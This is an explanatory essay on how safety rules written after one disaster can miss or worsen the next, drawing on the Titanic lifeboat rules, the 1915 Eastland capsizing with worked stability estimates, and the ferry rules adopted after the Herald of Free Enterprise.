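# Safety rules written for the last accident: how they cause or miss the next one

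## What it means for a rule to fit the last accident too closely

The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with lifeboat places for about half of the people aboard, and in response governments moved to require boats for everyone. The owners of the excursion steamer *Eastland* had just added boats and rafts when it rolled over at a Chicago wharf in July 1915, killing 844 people. The new equipment had made an already unsteady ship more top-heavy.

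Much of safety law begins with a disaster. Investigators work out how people died, and a legislature or agency writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Many such rules have saved lives. But a rule fits the last accident too closely when it is so specific to the details of that accident that it doesn't cover other ways the same harm can happen.

An accident mechanism is the chain of physical, human or financial events by which an accident happened. A ship that floods slowly and sinks upright may drown as many passengers as one that rolls over within minutes, but the mechanisms have little in common, and lifeboats help far more in the slow sinking. An overfitted rule matches one accident's mechanism so closely that it does little against other mechanisms of the same harm, or makes them worse. A countervailing risk is a danger created or increased by a measure meant to reduce a different danger. An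 overfitted rule may create no countervailing risk and still do nothing about the next disaster, while using up money and inspectors' time that could have gone elsewhere.

*The Trouble with Cases* makes a similar point about law. A court that makes policy through a lawsuit has only one set of facts before it, which may be unusual. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that ordinary rule-making increasingly has the same weakness, because it responds to notorious events that are often unrepresentative.

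### The analogy with statistics

The word "overfitting" comes from statistics, where a model overfits when it follows the chance features of its data along with the real pattern. Suppose a harbour office counts 1, 3, 2 and 5 minor collisions in four successive years. The best-fitting straight line rises by 1.1 collisions a year. It misses all four counts, one of them by 1.3, and forecasts 5.5 collisions for the fifth year. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, enough to pass exactly through all four points, but it forecasts 19 collisions for the fifth year and would be a poor guide to that year's staffing.

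Lawmakers after a disaster are in a similar position. They have very few data points, often one, and they can add a clause for every finding in the accident report, much as the cubic has a free number for every point. They can end up with a rule that would certainly have prevented the last accident but offers little assurance about the next. Haldane and Madouros (2012), writing after the financial crisis, argued more generally that the best policy responds to every detail when the probabilities are known, but that a complex environment often calls for simple rules when they are unknown.

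The analogy is also imperfect in other ways. A safety rule changes what people do, whereas the harbour office's curve has no effect on next year's collisions. Owners bolt required equipment onto old designs, and firms shift to whatever the rule leaves out. Accidents also tend to happen where exposure is greatest or precautions are weakest, rather than as random draws from a fixed pool, so a first disaster is some evidence that its mechanism was likely. A thorough investigation yields far more than a single number, because it traces causes, some of which will be common to many mechanisms. A rule written after one accident is therefore not necessarily overfitted.

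### A worked example with ten mechanisms

Suppose a certain kind of disaster can happen through ten independent mechanisms, each with a 1% chance in any year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 10% a year (9.6% exactly, because more than one can happen in the same year). One mechanism then produces a disaster, and the government writes a rule that removes 90% of that mechanism's risk.

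| | Mechanism that the rule targets | A second mechanism | The other eight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 1% | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| After the rule | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 9.1% |
| After the rule, if it doubles the second mechanism | 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 10.1% |

The rule is highly effective against its target but lowers the total risk by less than a tenth. One large side effect can turn that gain into a small loss. The gain would also vanish if the rule raised each of the nine other risks by a tenth.

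The average wait between disasters goes from ten years to eleven in the good case and to 9.9 in the bad one, differences far too small for an official to notice over a career. In both cases the original accident should now recur about once in a thousand years, so anyone who judges the rule by whether *that* accident has happened again will call it a success.

Accident-driven rules help least, however, when all the risks are equal. Suppose one mechanism carries a 5% chance of disaster and the other nine share the remaining 5%. The first disaster then has an even chance of coming from the dominant mechanism. A rule that removes 90% of the risk from whichever mechanism caused it will lower the total by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 0.9 when all ten are equal. The benefit of legislating against the last disaster therefore depends heavily on how unevenly the risk is spread, which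 is seldom known at the time.

### Why disasters produce such rules

Part of the explanation is political. A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that moves a problem to the top of the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997. Under Birkland's definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event is sudden and fairly rare, does or threatens harm concentrated on a place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. It opens a short window for new policy, which lasts while the public and the press pay attention to the disaster and the recovery. How people frame the problem during that window narrows the solutions they consider. A proposal that addresses the visible cause has an advantage then, because a proposal that covers the other nine mechanisms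 needs studies that nobody has done yet.

Birkland (2018) has himself urged caution about the idea that focusing events hasten policies aimed at the "real" problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that many disasters change no policy, that a single event tends not to open a window for policy change unless experience of the problem has been accumulating, and that a new law does not prove learning. Many post-disaster laws just give more money to existing institutions, and an ineffective law of this kind fails differently from one that fits the last accident too closely.

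People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Brookings' *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* illustrates this with one week of July 1996, in which 842 people died on American roads and 230 died when TWA flight 800 exploded off New York. The national media covered none of the road crashes, while the explosion became the year's top press story. In a poll days later, 83% of regular fliers said airlines and government should spend more on air safety, even if tickets became more expensive.

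Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how such a reaction can reinforce itself. Some people adopt a belief about a danger because others appear to hold it and they have little information of their own. Others voice the belief because they would lose approval by dissenting. Each time someone expresses the belief, the danger becomes easier to recall and so seems more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade. Activists, companies and officials who understand it can try to start one. Kuran and Sunstein grant that these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but they fear lasting mistakes in law and would shield civil servants from sudden mass demands. *Fear of Democracy*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), objects to Sunstein's wider programme on the grounds that risk rules also endorse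 contested cultural visions. It calls for procedures that respect those differences as well as the facts. A demand for action after a disaster may express a judgement about what people are owed, which better statistics would not settle.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003, reprinted from 1975) gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a British campaign against the Gurkhas in Nepal in 1814. He told some readers nothing about the outcome and told others, often falsely, that one of four possible outcomes had occurred. Readers who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. This was the largest difference among 24 such comparisons. In every comparison, readers told that an outcome had occurred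 gave it a higher average probability than those told nothing, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

In the same experiments, knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Readers who believed the British had won rated the relevance of British officers having learned caution after early defeats at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Investigators who know which accident occurred may likewise give weight to the facts that led to it and overlook others that pointed to a different disaster.

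The strength of the bias is uncertain. Fischhoff's second experiment asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they largely failed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful repetition, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect. The other was also a study of depressive symptoms, and its result is worded almost identically, so it may not be independent. It would be unwise to rest much of the case on this one experiment.

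An inquiry's remit can tie its recommendations too closely to one accident even when the investigators have no psychological bias. Investigators asked how one ship sank will, if they do their work well, list measures that would have kept that ship afloat. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, distinguishes inquiry commissions appointed for a single crisis from standing investigation bodies. A standing body can compare one event with others in its files, but its task may still be narrow. As Brookings notes, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, looks for causes and suggests reforms but cannot impose them. The Federal Aviation Administration decides what to implement, so it, rather than the people who know most about the accident, must weigh a remedy against its costs and its effects on other dangers.

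### Trading one risk for another

Risk analysts speak of a risk-risk trade-off when a measure that reduces one risk creates another. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects case studies of such trade-offs in American health and environmental measures. The risk a measure is meant to reduce is called the target risk, and the risks it creates or increases are called countervailing risks. The analyst's job is to weigh the fall in the target risk against any rise in countervailing risks.

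Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites federal figures on airbags from their introduction in the 1980s to early 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 lives saved for each one lost. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, a ratio of about five to one. By this count both types saved more people than they killed, but the children killed would often have survived the crash without the airbag. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the occupant could protect both groups better, and Wiener considers this kind of innovation the best way out of such trade-offs.

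How to weigh a new danger created by a safety rule depends on who bears it and whether it is the same kind of harm. If a rule meant to prevent drowning makes the same passengers more likely to drown in another way, counting the lives saved and lost can show whether the rule helps. If the danger moves to other people or takes another form, someone has to judge whether that is fair or how to compare the different harms.

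Wiener gives several reasons why regulators neglect side effects: agencies specialise, so the danger a rule creates may belong to a different office; some hazards attract little attention; vocal interest groups press for their own priorities; and analysis takes time. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, adds that no policy can be cautious about everything, since every precaution creates hazards of its own, and that availability, or how easily a hazard comes to mind, often determines which ones people notice. Neither argument is a case against regulation. Wiener thought it almost certain that risk regulation over the previous three decades had helped more than it had hurt, though he admitted that this is hard to test. He also warned that some claimed trade-offs are exaggerated, and that a regulator who waits to study every side effect leaves the original danger in place.

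### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

The form of a rule affects how easily it overfits. A prescriptive rule names the required equipment, dimension or procedure, such as a lifeboat seat for each person aboard. A performance-based rule names the required result, such as the ability to evacuate everyone aboard within thirty minutes, and leaves the means open. An inspector can count seats in an afternoon, but checking the evacuation time takes trials or calculations, which the owner usually understands better than the inspector.

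Prescriptive rules seem more likely to overfit, because they often require whatever equipment was missing in the last accident. But the same equipment can protect against accidents with different causes, as a sprinkler does with fires. A performance-based rule can also overfit if its test conditions are too narrow. If the thirty-minute limit applies only to a ship that stays upright, the rule is still written for a slow and level sinking.

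### Three tests for each case

Three questions help to check whether a disaster led to a rule and that rule led to a later disaster, because the order of events makes both easy to assume.

1. *Did the accident cause the rule?* Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, point out that some crises produce little regulation and some regulation arrives without a crisis, as the American acid rain programme of 1990 did. An accident may also cause a rule's passage without shaping its content. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, according to DeLeo and colleagues, and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Where the text of a rule is older than the accident, nobody can have fitted it to that accident.

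2. *Did the rule add to the later harm, or leave its mechanism open?* To show that a rule added to the harm, one has to reconstruct the later accident without it, and then set the result against the lives that the rule saved in the meantime. The charge of leaving a mechanism open is milder, since every rule leaves something open. It becomes serious if people knew of the other mechanism when they wrote the rule, or if the rule persuaded them that they had dealt with the whole danger.

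3. *Does a rival explanation fit better?* An inspector may have passed a ship or a building that broke the existing rule. The rule may have exempted it, or a legislature may have repealed the protection before the second accident. In such cases a broader rule might have failed in exactly the same way.

Hindsight can mislead the person applying these tests as easily as it misleads an inquiry, because the gap in the rule looks obvious to someone who knows how the second disaster happened. The best evidence that people could have seen the gap in advance is therefore a document from before that disaster, such as an engineer's warning, an objection to the draft rule, or a record of a near miss (an event that could have become an accident but did not).

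## Lifeboats after the Titanic and the capsizing of the Eastland

### From tonnage to passengers

Before 1912, British and American rules set the number of lifeboats by a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of enclosed volume, rather than by the number of people aboard. A witness at the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry into the loss of the *Titanic* confirmed that the British table was out of date. When it took effect in June 1894, its top row covered vessels of "10,000 and upwards", although the *Lucania*, then the largest ship afloat, already measured 12,952 tons. The *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, fell in the same row. According to the Solicitor-General's figures at the inquiry, the rules required 9,625 cubic feet of lifeboat space for the *Titanic*, and it carried 11,325. This was 18% more than required, but the lifeboats had places for only about half of the people aboard.

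Tonnage still had defenders after the sinking. In the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Sir Norman Hill*, the chairman of the government's advisory committee on merchant shipping called it the only practical standard. He thought the best test of whether a standard was practicable was to apply it to existing ships.

The United States changed its lifeboat rule within weeks. In April 1912 the head of the Steamboat Inspection Service, the federal agency that licensed passenger steamers, issued a circular that based lifeboat space on passenger capacity instead of tonnage. According to Christensen's *Remembering the Eastland* (2015), he also used the circular to remind local inspectors that overloading was a concern on excursion steamers, and to warn them that the service would hold them personally responsible for accidents related to stability. So the agency was already concerned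 about capsizing in the month the *Titanic* sank. But after the *Eastland* capsized, several inspectors testified that the law did not let them examine a ship's stability, and one district supervisor said his staff could not have done the calculations anyway.

The circular at first made the *Eastland* safer. The ship was then running excursions on Lake Erie and had too few boats and rafts, so its passenger limit fell from 2,200 to 2,000.

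Delegates from thirteen countries signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in London in January 1914. It required places in boats or pontoon rafts for everyone aboard and dealt with watertight bulkheads, radio and an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. The First World War kept the convention from taking effect as planned in July 1915. It applied to voyages between countries, so it would not have covered a day trip from Chicago to Indiana.

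Congress meanwhile took up the Seamen's Act, sponsored by Senator Robert La Follette. It was mainly a labour law, which ended imprisonment for desertion and regulated sailors' hours, wages and rations. The seamen's union had campaigned for such a law for some twenty years, and the sinking of the *Titanic* strengthened the case for its lifeboat provisions. President Wilson signed the act in March 1915, and it was to take effect in November. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania*, it required lifeboats for 75% of a vessel's passengers.

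According to Christensen, A. A. Schantz, an executive of the Detroit and Cleveland Navigation Company, told the Senate Commerce Committee in December 1913 that the Act would make ships top-heavy and would probably cause a Great Lakes vessel to capsize. He said some of the shallow-draught lake steamers "would turn 'turtle'" with the extra weight on their upper decks. Schantz's company stood to pay for the new equipment, so legislators had some reason to discount his warning. Still, he named the type of ship, the mechanism and the region nineteen months before the Eastland capsized.

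### What keeps a ship upright

A floating ship's weight acts downward through its centre of gravity, which rises when people climb to an upper deck and falls when the crew fill tanks in the bottom. The water pushes upward through the centre of buoyancy, the centre of the underwater part of the hull. When the ship heels, more of the hull goes under on the low side, so the centre of buoyancy moves towards that side. A vertical line through the new centre of buoyancy crosses the ship's centreline at a point called the metacentre.

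The metacentric height is the distance, in feet or inches, from the centre of gravity up to the metacentre, and it describes how strongly a ship resists the first few degrees of heel. The Marine Review (1915), a Cleveland shipping journal, explained after the disaster that a ship returns upright if the metacentre is above the centre of gravity and rolls further over if it is below. Smithsonian magazine's article defines metacentric height as the distance between fully upright and the heel at which the ship capsizes, but that describes a ship's range of stability.

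For angles up to about 10 degrees, Titanicology gives the sideways distance between the two forces as the metacentric height times the sine of the angle. At 10 degrees, a ship with a metacentric height of two feet has a lever of 4.2 inches pulling it upright, while a ship with a metacentric height of four inches has a lever of 0.7 inches.

Those two heights are close to the real case. Hilton (1995), in *Eastland*, his history of the ship, held that such a vessel would normally have had two to four feet when fully loaded. According to Smithsonian magazine, alterations had reduced the *Eastland*'s to four inches by July 1915. The Marine Review quoted a textbook that put the usual minimum for medium-sized cargo-laden steamers at one foot, and mentioned one vessel that had behaved well with 0.6 feet, or about seven inches, which is still well above the *Eastland*'s four.

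Owners had a reason to avoid too much stability. A ship with a large metacentric height snaps back from each roll, and passengers are more comfortable on a ship with a small one, which rolls slowly.

Loose water makes matters worse. In a full tank the water cannot shift, but in a part-filled tank it runs to the low side as the ship heels, and its weight then helps to push that side down. This is the free-surface effect. For a rectangular tank, at small angles:

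loss of metacentric height = (length × width³ ÷ 12) × weight of a cubic foot of water ÷ weight of the ship

The depth of the water does not appear in the formula, so a shallow layer can do as much harm as a half-full tank. Width matters most, because the formula cubes it. On a ship of 2,600 tons, a part-filled tank 40 feet long and 15 feet wide reduces the metacentric height by 1.6 inches, and doubling the tank's width raises the loss to 13 inches. Water in the bottom of a ship also lowers the centre of gravity, which makes the ship more stable. A full ballast tank is therefore a clear benefit, but while the crew are still filling it, the movement of the water also reduces stability.

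### The Eastland before 1915

The Jenks Shipbuilding Company of Port Huron, Michigan, finished the *Eastland* in 1903. The yard normally built freighters and never built another passenger ship. The customer wanted speed, and an account reprinted in US Deadly Events' *Crowded SS Steamer Eastland rolls-over at dock, Chicago, IL* describes a contract that added $2,500 to the price for each quarter of a mile per hour above 20 and deducted the same amount for each quarter below. The ship also had to cross a sandbar at South Haven, Michigan, so the hull was shallow as well as narrow.

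According to Christensen, who draws on Hilton here, the yard calculated the metacentric height and then apparently changed the design, shortening the ship by 60 feet and adding a passenger deck. No rule required an inclining test, and neither the yard, the owner nor the inspectors carried one out afterwards. In this test, engineers move known weights across the deck and measure how far the ship leans, which gives its true metacentric height.

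The shallow hull made the ship depend on water ballast. The crew emptied the tanks to cross the bar and refilled them for the open lake. The ship had ten tanks, five on each side, and none had a gauge. Engineers estimated how full they were by timing the pumps or lowering a dipstick down the vent pipe. They could not pump water from one side to the other, or fill one side while emptying the other. The Shipyard Blog's *Did the Titanic Help Sink the Eastland?* adds that the tanks were wide enough for water to slosh when they were partly full, but gives no dimensions.

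In June 1904 inspectors raised the *Eastland*'s passenger limit from 2,800 to 3,300. A month later the ship nearly capsized on a trip from South Haven to Chicago. Ira Mansfield, a Chicago hull inspector who was aboard, later testified that it leaned about 20 degrees with some 1,200 people on the roof, twice the number orders allowed there. He put the total aboard at 2,270, based on counted tickets, while Smithsonian magazine gives 3,000. Frank Dority, its captain at the time, said he had been crossing the bar without water ballast. He considered the ship safe "under all circumstances" if its tanks held water in the right places.

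After this near miss, Mansfield and his fellow inspectors cut the passenger limit. They also ordered the captain, the chief engineer and the company president to keep water in the tanks at all times, The Marine Review reported. The order was sensible, but it went to three people at one company, and the ship changed hands several times over the next ten years.

The inspectors at Cleveland judged the *Eastland*'s stability by watching how it behaved. Captain Nelson, the district supervisor, went out with more than 2,300 newsboys in June 1907, saw nearly all of them climb to the top deck, and concluded that it was a good boat. He later raised its excursion limit from 2,200 to 2,400, though the limit went back to 2,200 before the cut of 1912. Nelson told the federal inquiry, in testimony printed in *The Marine Review*, that he would never have allowed even 2,000 passengers if he had thought the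 crew would not use the ballast tanks. So the limit depended on a precaution that the crew could skip. The public was less confident than Nelson, and one owner bought half-page newspaper advertisements offering a reward to anyone who could show that the ship was unseaworthy.

The St. Joseph-Chicago Steamship Company bought the Eastland in 1914 and took it back to Lake Michigan. A company official told the coroner's inquest that he knew little about the boat except that it had been a bargain.

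### The summer of 1915

That spring, workers laid concrete over rotting wood on two of the decks. Estimates of the concrete's weight range from 30 to nearly 60 tons. In early July the owners added three lifeboats and six rafts, weighing an estimated 10 to 14 tons, to the hurricane deck at the top of the ship. Robert Reid, a federal inspector, then issued a new certificate allowing the ship to carry 2,570 people, including up to 2,500 passengers. Nobody calculated how the concrete or the added boats affected the ship's stability.

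By Christensen's figures, the ship now had 11 boats and 37 rafts with places for 776 people, or 30% of those it could carry. Its original six boats held 120, or 20 each. If the later boats were the same size, the rafts held about 15 each, and the July additions provided about 150 places. At 30%, those places let the ship carry about 500 more people. The owners could sell more than three extra fares for every new place, and about 350 of the additional passengers would have had no place in a boat or raft.

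Shortly after 7 a.m. on 24 July, Western Electric workers and their families were boarding for the company picnic at about 50 a minute. The ballast tanks were empty or nearly so. An oiler testified that the crew had emptied some of them at about 6.30, as they did every morning in Chicago harbour. He said they often used the port tanks to bring the starboard gangway level with the dock.

The ship leaned slightly towards the dock, straightened, and then began to lean towards the river. Chief engineer Joseph Erickson ordered water into two of the five tanks on the dock side because those two responded fastest, and reportedly said later that he had thought two were enough. Christensen writes that the ship twice recovered from leans of 10 to 15 degrees but did not recover the third time. At about 30 degrees, water came in through hatches and open portholes, and the crew could no longer get passengers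 to climb towards the high side. At 7.28 the lean reached 45 degrees, and within two minutes the *Eastland* lay on its side in 20 feet of water, still tied to the dock. Estep (1915), writing in the same shipping journal, put the whole sequence at about 17 minutes.

Nobody had time to launch the Eastland's lifeboats, and hundreds of the 844 victims drowned in sight of the street. A dispatch from Washington in The Marine Review called the boats and rafts "worse than useless" because boats slid from their places and swept people into the river.

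### How much the boats mattered

A rough calculation can separate the effect of the boats from everything else. A weight added above the centre of gravity raises that centre, and so reduces the metacentric height, by:

added weight × its height above the centre of gravity ÷ displacement

Displacement is the weight of the whole ship. The usual figure for the *Eastland* is 2,600 tons, an estimate that can be checked against the ship's dimensions. The hull was 265 feet long and 38 feet wide, and drew 14 feet. A box of that size would displace about 4,400 tons of fresh water. A fast steamer's hull fills perhaps 50 to 60% of its box, which gives 2,200 to 2,600 tons.

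The estimate assumes 500 extra passengers, taking the earlier limit to be the 2,000 set at Cleveland. *The Eastland* (FitzHenry, 1935), the appeal court's opinion on the owners' liability, gives the limits for 1903, 1904 and July 1915 but not for 1914, and the Cleveland limit is the last on record before then. The number of boat places supports a similar figure. Without the July additions, the ship had about 626 places, enough at 30% for about 2,070 people including crew. The Marine Review put the weight of the 2,572 people aboard at 193 tons, or 150 pounds each.

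The heights in the table are assumptions, based on a centre of gravity about 17 feet above the keel and decks about eight feet apart.

| Added weight | Tons | Assumed height above the centre of gravity | Estimated loss of metacentric height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three boats and six rafts | 10 to 14 | 25 feet | 1.2 to 1.6 inches |
| Concrete | 30 to 60 | 5 feet | 0.7 to 1.4 inches |
| 500 more passengers | 37.5 | 15 feet | 2.6 inches |
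| Total | 78 to 112 | | 4.4 to 5.6 inches |

By this estimate, the extra passengers allowed aboard because of the lifeboats reduced the ship's stability more than the lifeboats themselves did. Together, they lowered its metacentric height from about eight inches to about four.

That difference could have mattered a great deal. If 500 people on a 2,600-ton ship move ten feet towards one side, the tangent of the angle of lean equals their combined weight times the distance, divided by the product of the ship's displacement and metacentric height. With a metacentric height of four inches the ship leans about 23 degrees, with eight inches about 12, and with two feet about 4. The first two results are rough, because the formula is reliable only up to about 10 degrees. But 23 degrees is close to the angle at which the *Eastland* began to flood.

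By the same figures, most of the problem had other causes. The ship was 20 inches short of the lowest normal value on the day, and the boats and extra passengers account for about a fifth of that gap. Without them, the ship would have had eight inches, still only a third of the lowest normal value.

Several things could shift the estimate. If the ship weighed only 2,000 tons with its tanks empty, every loss in the table grows by 30%. The other 31 rafts would add two inches to the loss if the owners put them all aboard after 1912, but Christensen does not say when they were added. Inspectors had allowed 2,200 passengers under the old tonnage rule, however, and if only the 300 passengers above that limit are counted as extra, the combined effect of people and boats falls to about three inches. The estimate also leaves out the small change in the metacentre as a heavier ship sits lower in the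 water.

### Testing the popular story

In the usual account, a law passed because of the *Titanic* required the *Eastland* to carry lifeboats, and the lifeboats capsized it. According to gCaptain's *Titanic Movie*, the nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum uses the term "Eastland phenomena" for well-intentioned safety efforts that reduce safety.

The Seamen's Act is the wrong law in that story, because it did not take effect until more than three months after the disaster. The *Eastland* also fell far short of the Act's requirements, with places for 30% of those aboard when, according to Smithsonian magazine, the Act required 75%. The Marine Review's Washington dispatch said that the Act had "absolutely no bearing" on the case and contained nothing about hull construction. Its writer was right about the dates but hardly neutral, and was arguing against supporters of the Act, who were citing the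 disaster as a reason not to repeal it.

The Act may still have influenced the owners. Christensen writes that they feared its effect on their passenger limit and added boats in advance. But the circular of April 1912 was the rule that let them carry more passengers in July 1915 because they had added boats. No other rule required anyone to check whether the ship could safely carry the extra boats or passengers. The owners could have left the extra boats off and kept the lower passenger limit.

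The *Eastland* was also dangerous long before the *Titanic* disaster led anyone to think of adding lifeboats. It nearly capsized in 1904, eight years before the *Titanic* sank, and leaned heavily again in 1906. Estep described it as known to be "tender", or weakly stable, throughout its career. The *Marine Review* suspected that nobody competent had calculated its stability when it was built.

In 1935 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld findings that the engineer, Erickson, had negligently handled the ballast tanks, and that the ship was seaworthy and fit to carry passengers "if properly handled". The ruling is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks. The case was about whether the owners could limit what they paid, which depended on whether the company's managers had known of the fault. Judge FitzHenry did not reweigh the engineering evidence, because under the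 rule he applied, the lower court's findings stood if any substantial evidence supported them. Those findings came from a commissioner whom the court appointed twelve years after the disaster.

Hilton disagreed with the verdict. According to Smithsonian magazine, he thought that Erickson's death during the long litigation had made him a convenient man to blame, and that the real fault lay in a badly designed boat that the safety measures after the *Titanic* had made top-heavy.

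The testimony offers some support to each side. Dority and Nelson both thought the ship acceptable with its tanks properly filled, and on 24 July the tanks were nearly empty. But the oiler said the crew emptied tanks every morning in Chicago. If he was right, that practice alone does not explain why the ship capsized that day, and the larger load and the new weight on top are obvious possible causes. It is hard to call a ship safe "if properly handled" when its engineer cannot tell how much water is in the tanks. The Marine Review said in an editorial that incompetent handling of the ballast in a weakly stable ship had very likely caused the disaster, and it held the government responsible for inspection laws that allowed it.

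The lifeboat rule probably contributed to the capsizing, mostly by letting the owners sell more tickets. It did not create the instability, and we cannot tell from the estimate above whether the ship would have stayed upright that morning with 2,000 passengers and no new boats. An inclining test would have exposed the danger under either boat rule. The more serious gap was that no American inspector had the authority to require one.

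### The stability rules that followed

The first response came within two weeks of the capsizing, when Chicago required stability tests for large passenger steamers on the Great Lakes. On 5 August 1915 a naval engineer supervised a test of the *Christopher Columbus*. Workers loaded 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each onto its top decks, a weight equal to about 5,000 passengers, and then moved the bags to one side. The ship leaned 12 degrees, and the experts aboard judged that it had passed.

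On the same day, a federal board of inquiry set up by Commerce Secretary William Redfield delivered its preliminary report. The report proposed that a board of naval architects approve the plans and stability of steam merchant ships over 100 tons before they could carry anyone, and approve any later alterations. It also proposed that the district supervisor approve every increase in passenger numbers. Until Congress acted, inspectors were to ask for an inclining test whenever they had reason to doubt a ship's stability.

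These proposals were broader than the lifeboat circular. A check on every alteration would have caught the concrete as well as the boats, and it would also apply to anything the next owner installed.

The board never finished its work. Christensen attributes this to restrictions imposed by the criminal investigation. The Sunday Oregonian's *Redfield Fails to Fix Disaster Cause* (1916) called the inquiry a whitewash to protect federal officials and noted that Redfield had dropped it when he left Chicago. Meanwhile, a state grand jury indicted the captain, the engineer and four company officers, but no court convicted any of them.

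Congress took up the passenger limits first. A law of February 1917, almost nineteen months after the disaster, allowed district supervisors to reduce a ship's limit and required their approval for any increase. A right to appeal local inspectors' decisions followed in June 1918.

The proposal that dealt most directly with stability, a board of naval architects, took longest. The head of the inspection service asked for it in one annual report after another. By 1922 the service had accepted the American Bureau of Shipping's standards for hulls, boilers and machinery in its rules, which gave inspectors a uniform standard for ship construction, but there was still no board. According to Christensen, all of the 1915 recommendations eventually entered federal law or regulation. Engineers at the Coast Guard's Marine Safety Center now approve the plans of American commercial vessels, and the Coast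 Guard's simplified stability test allows a passenger boat to lean no more than 14 degrees.

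## Ferry rules after the Herald of Free Enterprise and the Estonia

### Water on a car deck

Loose water on the *Eastland* shifted in tanks at the bottom of the hull, but on a car ferry it can spread over a deck as wide as the ship.

Vehicles drive onto a roll-on/roll-off (ro-ro) ferry through a door at one end and leave through a door at the other. The design became popular because loading is fast. According to the International Maritime Organization (IMO, 1997), the United Nations agency for shipping, Dover handled about 10,000 cars a year by crane until its first drive-on berths opened in 1953, and over 100,000 in the first year after that.

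Most ships have bulkheads, upright walls across the hull that confine flooding to one part of it. A ferry has them below the car deck, but fixed bulkheads on the car deck would block vehicles. International rules require a passenger ferry's car deck to be above the waterline, so it should stay dry. If water does reach it, the water can run from one end to the other.

In 1994 passenger ro-ros were no more likely to be lost than other ships. But between 1989 and 1994 they accounted for a third of deaths in accidents at sea (1,544 of 4,583), although they made up a small fraction of the world's fleet.

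The free-surface formula used for the *Eastland*'s tanks gives an upper bound on the danger. Take a car deck 100 metres long and 20 metres wide, on a ship assumed to weigh 12,000 tonnes, with water at one tonne per cubic metre:

loss of metacentric height = (100 × 20³ ÷ 12) × 1 ÷ 12,000 = 5.6 metres

For a ship that starts with a metacentric height of 1.5 metres, the formula gives a new height of minus 4.1 metres, whether the water is a metre deep or a millimetre. That can't be right for a millimetre, because the formula assumes that the water still reaches both sides of the deck as the ship leans. A thin layer soon runs off the high side and then acts much like a fixed weight on the low side.

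The table follows the water to the low side of the same ship. It assumes an empty deck and no further flooding.

| Average depth of water | Weight | Lean at which the high side of the deck runs dry | Lean at which the ship comes to rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 200 tonnes | 0.6 degrees | about 5 degrees |
| 25 cm | 500 tonnes | 1.4 degrees | about 12 degrees |
| 50 cm | 1,000 tonnes | 2.9 degrees | about 23 degrees |

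The two larger angles are rough estimates, like those above 10 degrees for the *Eastland*. Ten centimetres of water would leave this ship leaning. The lean becomes deadly if it brings an opening closer to the sea and more water comes in, or if lorries break loose and slide to the low side.

A wall along the middle of the deck helps. If it completely separated the two halves, the upper bound would fall from 5.6 metres to 1.4 metres.

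Regulators knew about the problem early. In 1953 heavy seas broke in the stern door of the *Princess Victoria*, and 133 people died. In 1976 France asked IMO to consider special rules for cargo ro-ros, including a requirement for more hull above the waterline. An IMO sub-committee decided the next year that ro-ros needed no stability rules of their own. Its members worried about loose water on car decks, but their concern led only to a circular about drains.

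### The Herald of Free Enterprise

In March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow door open. Water flooded the car deck and the ferry soon capsized, killing 193 people. The British inquiry traced the flooding to the open door. IMO's *Safety of ro-ro ferries* counts the disaster among several in the late 1980s that were clearly caused by human error, with management faults contributing.

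Britain asked IMO for emergency changes to SOLAS, the safety convention that began after the *Titanic*, and based many of its proposals on the inquiry's findings. IMO adopted a first package in April 1988, and it took effect only 18 months later. It required lights or other indicators on the bridge for any door that could cause major flooding if left open, and a camera or leak detector to warn the bridge of water coming through those doors. Ships also needed patrols or cameras on the car deck and emergency lamps that would work at any angle of lean.

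The second package followed in October 1988. It required crews to lock the cargo doors before sailing and keep them locked until the next berth. It also required a survey of passenger ships at least every five years to check whether alterations had changed their weight. Such a survey would have detected the weight of the concrete on the *Eastland*'s decks.

Its main element was SOLAS 90, a new standard of damage stability, which is a ship's ability to stay afloat and upright after part of it has flooded. Under this standard, a ship with a hole of a specified size in its side may lean no more than 15 degrees before the crew correct the lean. The calculation allows for wind, passengers crowding to one side and lifeboats being launched on one side.

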